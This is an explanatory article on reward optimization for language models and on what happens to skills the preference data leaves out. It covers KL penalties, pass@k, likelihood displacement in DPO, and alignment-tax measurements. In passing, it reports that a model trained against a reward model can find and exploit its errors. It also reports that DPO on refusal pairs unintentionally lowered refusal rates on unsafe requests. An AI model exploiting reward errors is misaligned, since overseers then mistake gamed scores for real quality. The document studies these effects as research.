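# What happens to skills absent from the preference data during reward optimization

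## How reward optimization works and what its data leaves out

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant in stages, and the later stages use reward optimization, which trains the model to raise a numerical score called a reward. The score comes either from a second model fitted to comparisons of answers or from a program that checks whether an answer is right. Both methods need a set of prompts, and no such set covers more than a small part of what the model can do. Training can still change abilities those prompts don't cover. Unscored skills may get worse or improve, answers may become less varied, and the confidence the model expresses may match its accuracy less closely.

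### From raw text to a reward

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives higher probability to each next token in a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but answers questions badly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with a deadline in gambling law and then remarks about the calendar for 2009.

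Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good responses, which the model learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two more steps. The classic account is the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave of InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3. Contractors saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them. Prompts with ranked responses make up what researchers call preference data. A reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number r, then learns from every pair of a preferred response y_w and a less preferred one y_l by minimizing

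−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the reward model gives the human's choice a probability of 50%; if the preferred response scores 2 points higher, 88%. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so a pair carries no direct information about anything on which its two responses do not differ.

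In the last step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Averaged over the model's own responses, the quantity that training raises is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was when this training began. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from that copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

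Several algorithms carry out this step or replace parts of it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, makes responses more likely when their reward exceeds a learned estimate of the expected reward, and it clips the updates so that the model's probabilities change only a little at a time. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the learned estimate and compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program, such as one that runs the model's code against tests.

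Developers now chain these methods. The open model OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with SFT, continues with separate stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, and ends with RLHF. A skill can therefore be present in the data at one stage and absent at the next. The Rufus-Air developers kept tool-use prompts out of the final stage because the reward model could not score them reliably.

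### KL divergence and pass@k

The penalty in the formula above estimates a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all outcomes. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value. Forward KL averages over the starting model's outputs, while reverse KL averages over the trained model's outputs.

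Suppose the starting model replies to a certain prompt in English 90% of the time and in French 10%, and after training the shares are 99.9% and 0.1%. Then

- forward KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) ≈ 0.37
- reverse KL = 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.1) ≈ 0.10

If the trained model stops producing French entirely, forward KL becomes infinite, but reverse KL reaches only 0.105. Reverse KL gives almost no weight to responses the trained model no longer produces. InstructGPT's penalty is a reverse KL because it averages over the trained model's own responses.

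KL divergence describes how much a model's habits have moved. For what a model can do at all, as opposed to what it usually does, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, supplies the usual estimate: sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

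pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Results are then averaged over problems. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the measured 20% into the simpler expression 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 gives 0.67, and the Codex paper shows that this shortcut gives a consistent underestimate. The n answers must also be independent draws from the model, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

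Pass@k with a large k can reveal differences between models that have the same pass@1. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half has a pass@1 and a pass@100 of 0.5. A model that solves each problem on half its attempts also has a pass@1 of 0.5, but its pass@100 is almost 1.

### What InstructGPT's contractors ranked

InstructGPT is a useful example because OpenAI published what its data contained. The SFT set had about 13,000 training prompts, most of them written by contractors. OpenAI trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts and ran PPO on another 31,000 that had no human labels. Customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website supplied four fifths of the reward-model prompts and all of the PPO prompts. An automatic classifier identified about 96% of the data as English, though Ouyang and colleagues thought the true figure might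 be 99% or higher. The reward-model prompts break down by use as follows.

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (stories, emails, advertisements) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering (from a supplied text or list of options) | 2.6% |
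| Extraction | 1.9% |

Closed question answering therefore made up fewer than 900 of the 33,000 prompts. Two of the reading benchmarks on which PPO training lowered scores also use this kind of task. Those drops were part of a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". The ranked data was also narrower than the customers' requests because OpenAI generally told contractors to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked.

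Current data sets are larger and leave out different things. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model focused heavily on programming, lists about 260,000 prompts for its reinforcement learning stage. For the version that answers without visible reasoning, the mix is 23% mathematics, 22% code, 19% instruction following, 14% tool use, 13% reasoning puzzles and 9% knowledge questions. Every prompt has an answer that a program can check. There is no category for story-writing or brainstorming, which together made up more than half of InstructGPT's data.

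### Four ways a skill can be absent

What preference data leaves out depends on its coverage, which is the range of prompts, responses and response qualities it gives information about. Counting prompts by topic understates what is missing. A skill can fall outside the data's coverage in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

In the simplest case, no prompt calls for the skill. Ouyang and colleagues list the languages that their classifier found in InstructGPT's data, and the list includes Esperanto and Tibetan but not Hindi or Bengali. People who could have judged Bengali answers were available, since about a fifth of the contractors who answered a survey were Bangladeshi.

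A skill can also be missing from the preference data when the prompts call for it but no comparison depends on it. If someone asks for a bedtime story and all the responses are correctly spelled, the ranking may reflect plot or charm, but it gives the reward model no information about spelling. People's reasons for preferring one answer seem to fall into a fairly small number of categories. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 raters looked at pairs of chatbot answers, and 21 categories accounted for more than 90% of the reasons they chose. Checkable rewards produce the same gap. When every sampled answer to a prompt passes, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, and Mellum 2's developers discard such groups. Chang and colleagues go further in their reasoning and instruction-following stages, dropping prompts that the model already solves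 more than 80% of the time. This is a sensible use of computing time, but it means that skills the model has mastered stop receiving any signal.

In a third case, the responses differ on the skill, but the raters don't notice or don't care. Factual accuracy is an example. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. A rater might find a careful, correct answer only as good as a confident one that contains an error. InstructGPT's labelling instructions encouraged ties in such cases, and the developers dropped ties before training the reward model, so the difference in accuracy would be missing from the training data. A rater who prefers the confident answer does more damage, because the data then counts against accuracy.

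Finally, the model may never produce the behaviour, so reward cannot reinforce it. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) give an example in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a star-shaped network with ten arms of ten nodes each and asked for the path from the centre to a given tip. The model never sampled a correct path, so every reward was zero, and so was every gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the parameters). The plain algorithm failed, as did three methods meant for sparse rewards. When the researchers mixed in an equal share of easier networks, with five arms of five nodes each, the model learned the hard task as well. The choice of easier network mattered, because the model learned to explore only two branches when given two-armed networks and learned to look the answer up when the arms had two nodes.

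However, a few failed samples do not establish this last kind of absence. A behaviour with a probability of 1% will fail to appear in eight tries about 92% of the time. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems that a model had missed in all of its first eight attempts, and the model solved about 65% of them at some point during training. Progress on other problems presumably helped, as the easier networks did for Prakash and Buvanesh.

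### Shared parameters, and the difference between lost and hidden skills

Skills share parameters, so training on some can affect others that are absent from the data. Chang and colleagues warn that the order of their training stages does not protect earlier gains, since every later stage updates the same parameters. Mellum 2's developers cut back multiple-choice knowledge questions after observing that too many could hurt instruction following.

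Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, analyze the mechanism in a very small network. Its first layer multiplies an input k, which stands for the subject of a fact, by a matrix W to produce an internal representation h = Wk. A training step of size η on a new fact b changes W by −η δ_b k_bᵀ, where δ_b is the gradient of the error on b with respect to its representation. The representation of an old fact a therefore moves by −η δ_b (k_b · k_a), which is zero only if the two inputs don't overlap, so training on b can change the representation of a even though a wasn't trained on. When the gradients for many new facts point in the same direction, all the old representations shift together.

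In the experiments, this common shift caused recall of one group of old facts to collapse, but it barely changed how those facts were arranged relative to one another. The network still held the facts during the collapse, and recall partly returned as training continued on new facts alone. Only later did recall decline permanently.

A model has lost a skill when neither a different prompt nor a little retraining brings it back. If the ordinary prompt no longer elicits the skill but one of these does, the model has only changed its default. InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, but it could also write a competent story in French, so it evidently still had that skill. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that, after training on a topic-labelling task, answered a question about logical entailment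 with "Health and Wellness". Appending a meaningless string of characters to the prompt restored the correct answer.

If training goes on long enough, a model that has stopped using a skill by default can lose the skill itself. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained a small model on English and French and then tuned it on English alone, using SFT and no reinforcement learning. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth training step, but its internal representations still distinguished coherent French from scrambled French until after that step. It recovered French at once when the researchers reintroduced the language early, but relearned it markedly less well when they waited until the representations had begun to decay. Companion experiments on an artificial grammar suggest why the two changes happen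 at different times. A steady push from the training data suppresses the behaviour, in a time inversely proportional to the learning rate (the size of each update). The representations decay through accumulated random noise in the updates, in a time inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would double the time before the behaviour disappears and quadruple the time before the representations decay.

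## What the training objective implies for behaviour nobody scored

The training objective is reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In theory, it appears to protect skills absent from the preference data, for three reasons.

1. The reward does not depend on an unscored skill, so training gains nothing by changing it.
2. The penalty makes every departure from the reference model costly.
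3. Training finds the model that best trades reward against penalty.

The trained model should therefore keep the skill as it was. This is nearly right for a model that can adjust its answers to each prompt independently, and a short derivation gives the exact result. Each step of the argument fails to some degree for real language models.

### The exact optimum

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Written as a sum over all possible responses y, the objective is

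J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The values in square brackets don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this definition the objective becomes J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on the model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when π = π*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, gives this derivation and credits the result to earlier work. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the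 evidence.

Suppose the reference model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The reward multiplies each of the first two probabilities by exp(2), or 7.39. Dividing the resulting values of 3.69, 2.22 and 0.20 by their sum gives about 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03. The two rewarded answers keep their 5:3 ratio. A model that always gave the first answer would get a reward of 1, but the KL penalty would reduce its total to 0.65, below the untrained model's 0.80. The optimum's total is 0.91.

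For any two responses a and b, the formula implies

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

If the rewards are equal, the ratio does not change. If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the whole distribution stays where it was. (An unchanged ratio can still leave little variety, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that common settings make a one-answer optimum likely.)

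Even this ideal solution can change a trait that the reward ignores. Suppose that in the example the second and third answers are in French and the reward depends only on correctness. The French share falls from 50% to 40% because one of the French answers is wrong. This solution preserves the mix of languages only among equally rewarded answers.

### A network is not a lookup table

The derivation handles one prompt at a time. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states in its proof that the full objective is an average of separate problems, one per prompt, so solving each separately solves the whole. Rafailov and colleagues likewise assume a "non-parametric policy class" and state their solution only for prompts in the data set.

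A lookup table with a separate row of probabilities for every prompt would satisfy that assumption. Training would change the rows for the training prompts, and the others would keep their starting values only because no update reaches them. The objective doesn't include prompts outside the training set, so a model that answered them with gibberish would score just as well.

In a neural network, updates do affect unscored behaviours, through the shared parameters. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this with a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) of 2 million parameters. The model learned four operations on three-digit numbers one after another: addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition. Under standard training, its accuracy on the earlier operations collapsed completely as it learned each new one, whereas a lookup table would have kept all four.

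The same thing happens, less drastically, with a learned reward. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B on data about helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense question answering first improved and then declined. In their main method, they sampled several responses, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned on it, with no KL penalty. The result shows that a skill can change when nothing rewards the change, but it doesn't test whether a KL penalty would have preserved the skill.

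Training also may not reach the optimal distribution. Korbak and colleagues point out that there may be no setting of the network's parameters that produces it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO optimize only approximations of the objective.

### Reward models score what nobody compared

The reward can depend on a skill that is absent from the preference data, because the reward model fitted to that data scores any text. It will score a Bengali poem even if the raters never saw Bengali. Training determines the differences in score between responses that raters compared. Between other responses, the differences depend on how the network happens to generalize.

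Those accidental differences in reward appear in the exponent of the optimal policy. Suppose the data favours neither a formal nor a casual tone, but the reward model scores formal answers 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the default Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a formal answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. Korbak and colleagues add that a language model trained against such a reward can find and exploit its errors.

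Some gaps in the data are harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged. The optimum therefore depends on how the reward model scores Bengali answers to the same prompt relative to each other, not on whether it scores them higher than English answers to some other prompt.

This is a second reason for the penalty, which Rafailov and colleagues say keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. A program that checks answers has less of this problem because it gives every passing answer the same score. Training with it can still shift traits that go along with passing, as in the French example.

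### DPO and likelihood displacement

DPO does without a separate reward model, but it leaves a different quantity unconstrained. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, it minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4, the rejected response 0.4, and all other responses together 0.2. Training could move these to 0.80, 0.08 and 0.12, or to 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78. The loss is the same in both cases because the preferred response becomes ten times as likely as the rejected one. In the second case, however, most of the probability has gone to responses that nobody ranked. Comparisons linking every possible response would rule this out, but real data sets have only a few responses per prompt.

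Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss improves but the preferred responses become less probable on average. To test whether this happens even in a simple setting, they reduced DPO to a single prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After SFT on the preferred answers, they trained each model on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this ten times. The table gives some of the results, with the preferred answer's probability before training and at its largest drop.

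| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is harmless because the model's answer still expresses agreement. In the other rows, some of the probability went to answers with a different or even opposite meaning.

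A language model scores each candidate token by comparing an internal vector with that token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the internal vector along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Much of what the two words have in common, presumably including their negative meaning, cancels out in the subtraction, so the remaining direction can favour tokens that have little to do with "No".

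For longer responses, *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect of one training step. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The log probability of the preferred response changes in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l, so the response becomes less probable when the overlap g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the overlap was positive for 71% of the test pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set. For those pairs, lowering the probability of the rejected response also pushes down the probability of the preferred one. In one example from the data, both responses are the single word "Female." The average probability of preferred responses fell on held-out data as well as on the training examples.

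Jian and colleagues' analysis suggests that much of the displaced probability goes to whatever was already most likely under the model. They tested this with a small Qwen model on the question "11 × 12 = ?", using five correct responses as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected. They left the model's single most probable response out of both groups. During training, the preferred responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, as intended, but the omitted response also gained probability.

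Displacement can undo the behaviour that training is supposed to teach. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per unsafe request from each of two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They labelled refusals as better than compliance and trained each model on its own pairs. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the pair only ranked one refusal above another. Refusal rates on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. The training included no competing helpfulness objective that could explain the drops.

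Discarding pairs whose responses were too similar was the most effective remedy. Razin and colleagues measured similarity from the model's internal representations, and training on only the most distinct 5% of pairs raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Yang and colleagues instead reduce the weight on the rejected response, which makes the preferred response more probable but somewhat narrows the gap between the two. Displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record, but it is a serious problem when the unranked responses include ones that the developer wants to suppress.

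### How far a score can move for a given KL

The KL penalty guarantees that a skill changes little if the divergence is small on the same prompts used to measure that skill.

Let f(y) be the score of a response on some task, between 0 and 1. For one prompt, write P for the trained model's distribution over responses and Q for the reference model's. The change in expected score is

Σ f(y) [P(y) − Q(y)]

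This sum is largest if f is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the total probability that has moved from some responses to others, which statisticians call the total variation distance. The largest possible fall has the same size. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that this distance is at most √(KL/2). Therefore

|change in expected score| ≤ √(KL/2)

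The bound also holds for the average score over many prompts if KL is replaced by its average, because the square root of an average is at least as large as the average of the square roots. Total variation is symmetric, so the bound holds with KL taken in either direction.

A KL of 0.02 allows a change in probability of at most 0.1. The bound is nearly tight, since raising the probability of a correct answer on a yes-or-no question from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a KL of 0.0201. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to limit the increase in the probability of undesirable outputs. *TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version with √(2KL), which is twice as loose and would allow a change of 0.2.

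For long responses the bound soon becomes useless, because KL adds up over tokens. Once the total reaches 2, the bound reaches 1, which permits any change. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that most of its fine-tuning runs stay within a KL of 0.3 per token. At 0.3 per token, the total passes 2 by the seventh token. If a grader looks only at the final answer, the KL between the two models' final answers gives a better bound, since it is never larger than the KL between their full responses.

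### Small KL on training prompts, large KL elsewhere

The training objective penalizes KL averaged over training prompts. The bound for a skill missing from the data depends on the KL on prompts that call for that skill, which the average over training prompts does not limit.

A model with a single parameter w is enough to show this. It answers a prompt correctly with probability σ(wx), where x is a fixed number describing the prompt, and w starts at 0, so the model is right half the time on every prompt. We then train it on one prompt with x = 1, giving correct answers a reward 0.1 higher than wrong ones, with β = 0.5. The optimum has log odds of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so w becomes 0.2. On the training prompt, accuracy rises from 50% to 55% and the KL is only 0.005. On another prompt with x = −10, accuracy falls from 50% to 12% and the KL is 0.33. The model has reached the exact optimum of its objective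 with almost no KL penalty. Applying the bound with the training KL would have suggested a change of at most 5 percentage points on the other prompt, but accuracy there fell by 38 points.

Jung and colleagues give the general rule for small updates. If training changes the parameters by Δθ, the average KL on a set of prompts is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's output on those prompts is to each direction of change in the parameters. Every set of prompts has its own F. An update can therefore run along directions that barely affect mathematics problems but strongly affect translation.

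In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) measured this spread directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn (an arithmetic game, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions) and after each stage computed how far the model had moved on held-out prompts from all four. They compared GRPO without a KL penalty to evolution strategies, which tries random changes to all the parameters and moves toward the ones that score well. During the chemistry stage, the two methods moved the model by similar amounts on chemistry prompts (a KL of 1.31 for GRPO and 1.42 for evolution strategies). But over the same stage, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 0.5 points under GRPO and fell by 1.6 under evolution strategies.

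Across all stages, the average KL on the other three tasks was 23% of the KL on the trained task for GRPO and 53% for evolution strategies. These ratios varied widely among the three runs of each method, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A larger drift wasn't always harmful, because KL limits the size of a change but not its direction. By the end, evolution strategies had raised scores on a test of instruction following by 2.2 points, while GRPO had lowered them by 1.3.

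Khan and colleagues prove their bound for KL on the evaluation prompts, but they plot forgetting against KL on prompts from the new task. Forgetting rises with KL on the new task in their experiments, and *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that this KL reliably predicts forgetting. This is an empirical finding about the training methods and tasks in those experiments, and the theorem doesn't explain it. Other measures of drift don't always predict forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares an SFT run with a run in which the model learned from a teacher's feedback on its own responses. The two runs had almost identical drift as measured by maximum mean discrepancy (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the SFT run retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other retained 95%.

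A penalty on the training prompts can still help in practice, because a model that changes a lot on some prompts often changes a lot on others. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), adding a KL penalty to SFT on mathematics and programming generally reduced drift on separate alignment tests, and stronger penalties reduced it more. But to apply the bound to a particular skill, a developer has to measure KL on prompts that use that skill.

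## Which untrained skills get worse, and which improve

Tuning GPT-3 into InstructGPT made it worse at translating from French. A few hand-picked examples suggest that it also made the model better at following instructions in French. Almost none of the ranked data was in French. Later studies of other models have also found both losses and gains in skills that the training data barely touched. Interpreting such results requires knowing which earlier model the researchers used for comparison, and whether a lower score reflects a lost skill or a change in the model's default behavior.

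### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

An alignment tax is the performance a model loses on other tasks because of alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues worried that if alignment makes a model worse at certain tasks, people who need those tasks have an incentive to use an unaligned one. They measured the tax on public benchmarks, most of which have little in common with the requests of OpenAI's customers. The table gives scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. The PPO column shows plain PPO, without the pretraining data that OpenAI mixed in to recover the lost performance. "Zero-shot" prompts contain only the task, while "few-shot" prompts also contain worked examples.

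| Test | GPT-3, zero-shot | SFT, zero-shot | PPO, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | SFT, few-shot | PPO, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or comparing) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 |
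| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| RTE (judging whether a passage implies a claim) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 |

The three question-answering tests use F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. Translation uses BLEU, which similarly measures overlap in short sequences of words. The last two rows show the percentage of correct choices. The PPO model scores below GPT-3 on every test in the table except RTE. Its zero-shot SQuADv2 score and few-shot translation score are each about a third lower than GPT-3's.

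Comparing the PPO model only with GPT-3 overstates the harm from reinforcement learning on DROP and understates it on QuAC, because the comparison includes the effect of SFT. On zero-shot DROP, the PPO model is 14 points below GPT-3, but the SFT model was already 12 points below. On QuAC, SFT raised the score by almost 3 points, and the PPO model is 11 points below the SFT model.

The SFT column only approximates the model from which PPO started. The SFT model in the table was trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, while PPO started from a model trained on them for two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues also tracked DROP and SQuADv2 scores during a longer PPO run with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with pretraining data mixed in throughout. That model began above GPT-3 on both tests and ended slightly below it. If the 175-billion-parameter model also started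 above GPT-3, reinforcement learning caused more of the loss on DROP than the table suggests.

On zero-shot SQuADv2, larger models lost more. The PPO model scored below GPT-3 by 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion. The choice of baseline matters here too, because the smallest PPO model scored 8.5 points higher than the SFT model of the same size.

The PPO model did worse on DROP and QuAC even though OpenAI built its reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 already trained on several public benchmarks, including these two. The likely reason is that so few of the prompts used in reinforcement learning involved similar tasks.

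### Worked examples as a test of what remains

Some of these losses could come from models learning to write full, conversational answers rather than becoming worse at reading. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". If a model replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44", it includes all three reference words, but they make up only a third of its nine words, so its F1 on a plain word count is 0.5. The benchmark also cut each answer off at the first line break, so a model that began with an introductory line would get no credit for what followed.

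Few-shot prompts help separate these explanations because the examples show the model what form of answer to give. On DROP, the SFT model scored 12 points below GPT-3 without examples, but slightly above it when the prompt included four solved passages. The model could still do the task, but its default way of answering had changed.

The PPO model did not recover in the same way. With examples in the prompt, its gap to GPT-3 shrank from 14 points to 7.5 on DROP, from 20.6 to 17.8 on SQuADv2 and from 14.8 to 13.4 on translation, but grew from 8.0 to 9.4 on QuAC. The remaining gaps make a real loss of skill more likely but don't prove one. PPO may also have weakened the model's tendency to continue the pattern set by its examples, which few-shot prompting relies on. Briefly retraining the model on the old task would be a better test, as it was for the small model that stopped writing French.

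On HellaSwag, the PPO model scored only 3 to 4 points below GPT-3, a smaller loss than on the reading benchmarks. HellaSwag compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the supplied options, so the length and tone of the model's own writing don't affect the score. This hints that scoring may explain some of the larger loss on the reading benchmarks. But HellaSwag also tests a different skill, which could explain the whole difference.

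### CapTrack's wider set of tests

Benchmarks like these leave out most of what people notice about a chatbot, such as how long its answers are and what it refuses to do. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, tried to cover more of it. They took seven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 4 billion and 80 billion parameters, and tuned them on mixtures of general data with either legal or medical data. They then compared each model with its earlier self, using 28 benchmarks in three groups:

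- CAN covers what the model can do with a good prompt, including knowledge, reasoning, faithfulness to a source, and whether performance holds up when the wording, subject or language changes.
- WILL covers what the model does by default: whether it answers or refuses, how much information it gives, and how long and how heavily formatted its replies are.
- HOW covers how reliably the model carries out instructions, for example by keeping to a required format, using tools, citing sources and remembering commitments from earlier in a conversation.

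The grouping separates lost skills from changed defaults in the measurements. Many of the tests adapt existing benchmarks. For instance, Thede and colleagues tested format by asking for answers to ordinary mathematics and knowledge questions in a fixed data layout, and tested robustness by having another model reword the questions.

The paper reports each change as a percentage of the model's own earlier score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10%. It acknowledges that this makes a model with high scores look more stable than a weaker one that loses the same number of points.

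The companies that released all seven models had already instruction-tuned them, so the study measures how another round of tuning affects a finished assistant. This is common, since many organizations adapt models that others have built, but the results can't show what skills the models lost during their original preference training.

The main comparison is between SFT and DPO. The ordinary runs used different amounts of data and different learning rates for the two methods, so Thede and colleagues added a matched experiment with the same number of examples, subject mix, learning rate and batch size. On average, scores fell by 2.7% under DPO and 12.7% under SFT. DPO's advantage doesn't seem to come from learning less, because in the ordinary legal runs five of the seven models improved more under DPO than under SFT on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks.

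Among the skills in the CAN group, multilingual performance suffered most. The tests were school-level mathematics problems in ten languages and reading comprehension questions in six. After training on the legal data, scores in the affected model families fell by around 9% under DPO and by as much as 29.4% (for Llama) under SFT. Gemma models barely changed. Developers could easily miss such a drop. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% higher on an instruction-following test, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

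Model family made a large difference elsewhere too. These are the average changes after SFT on the legal data.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the key information included | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length and elaboration | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

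Model size was a much poorer guide to forgetting. Small models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, but Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting across the other skills. The skills also generally didn't change together. The median absolute correlation between changes in pairs of skills was only 0.21, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on another. Reply length, formatting and keeping commitments across turns were among the few that tended to change together.

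### Which of these changes are losses

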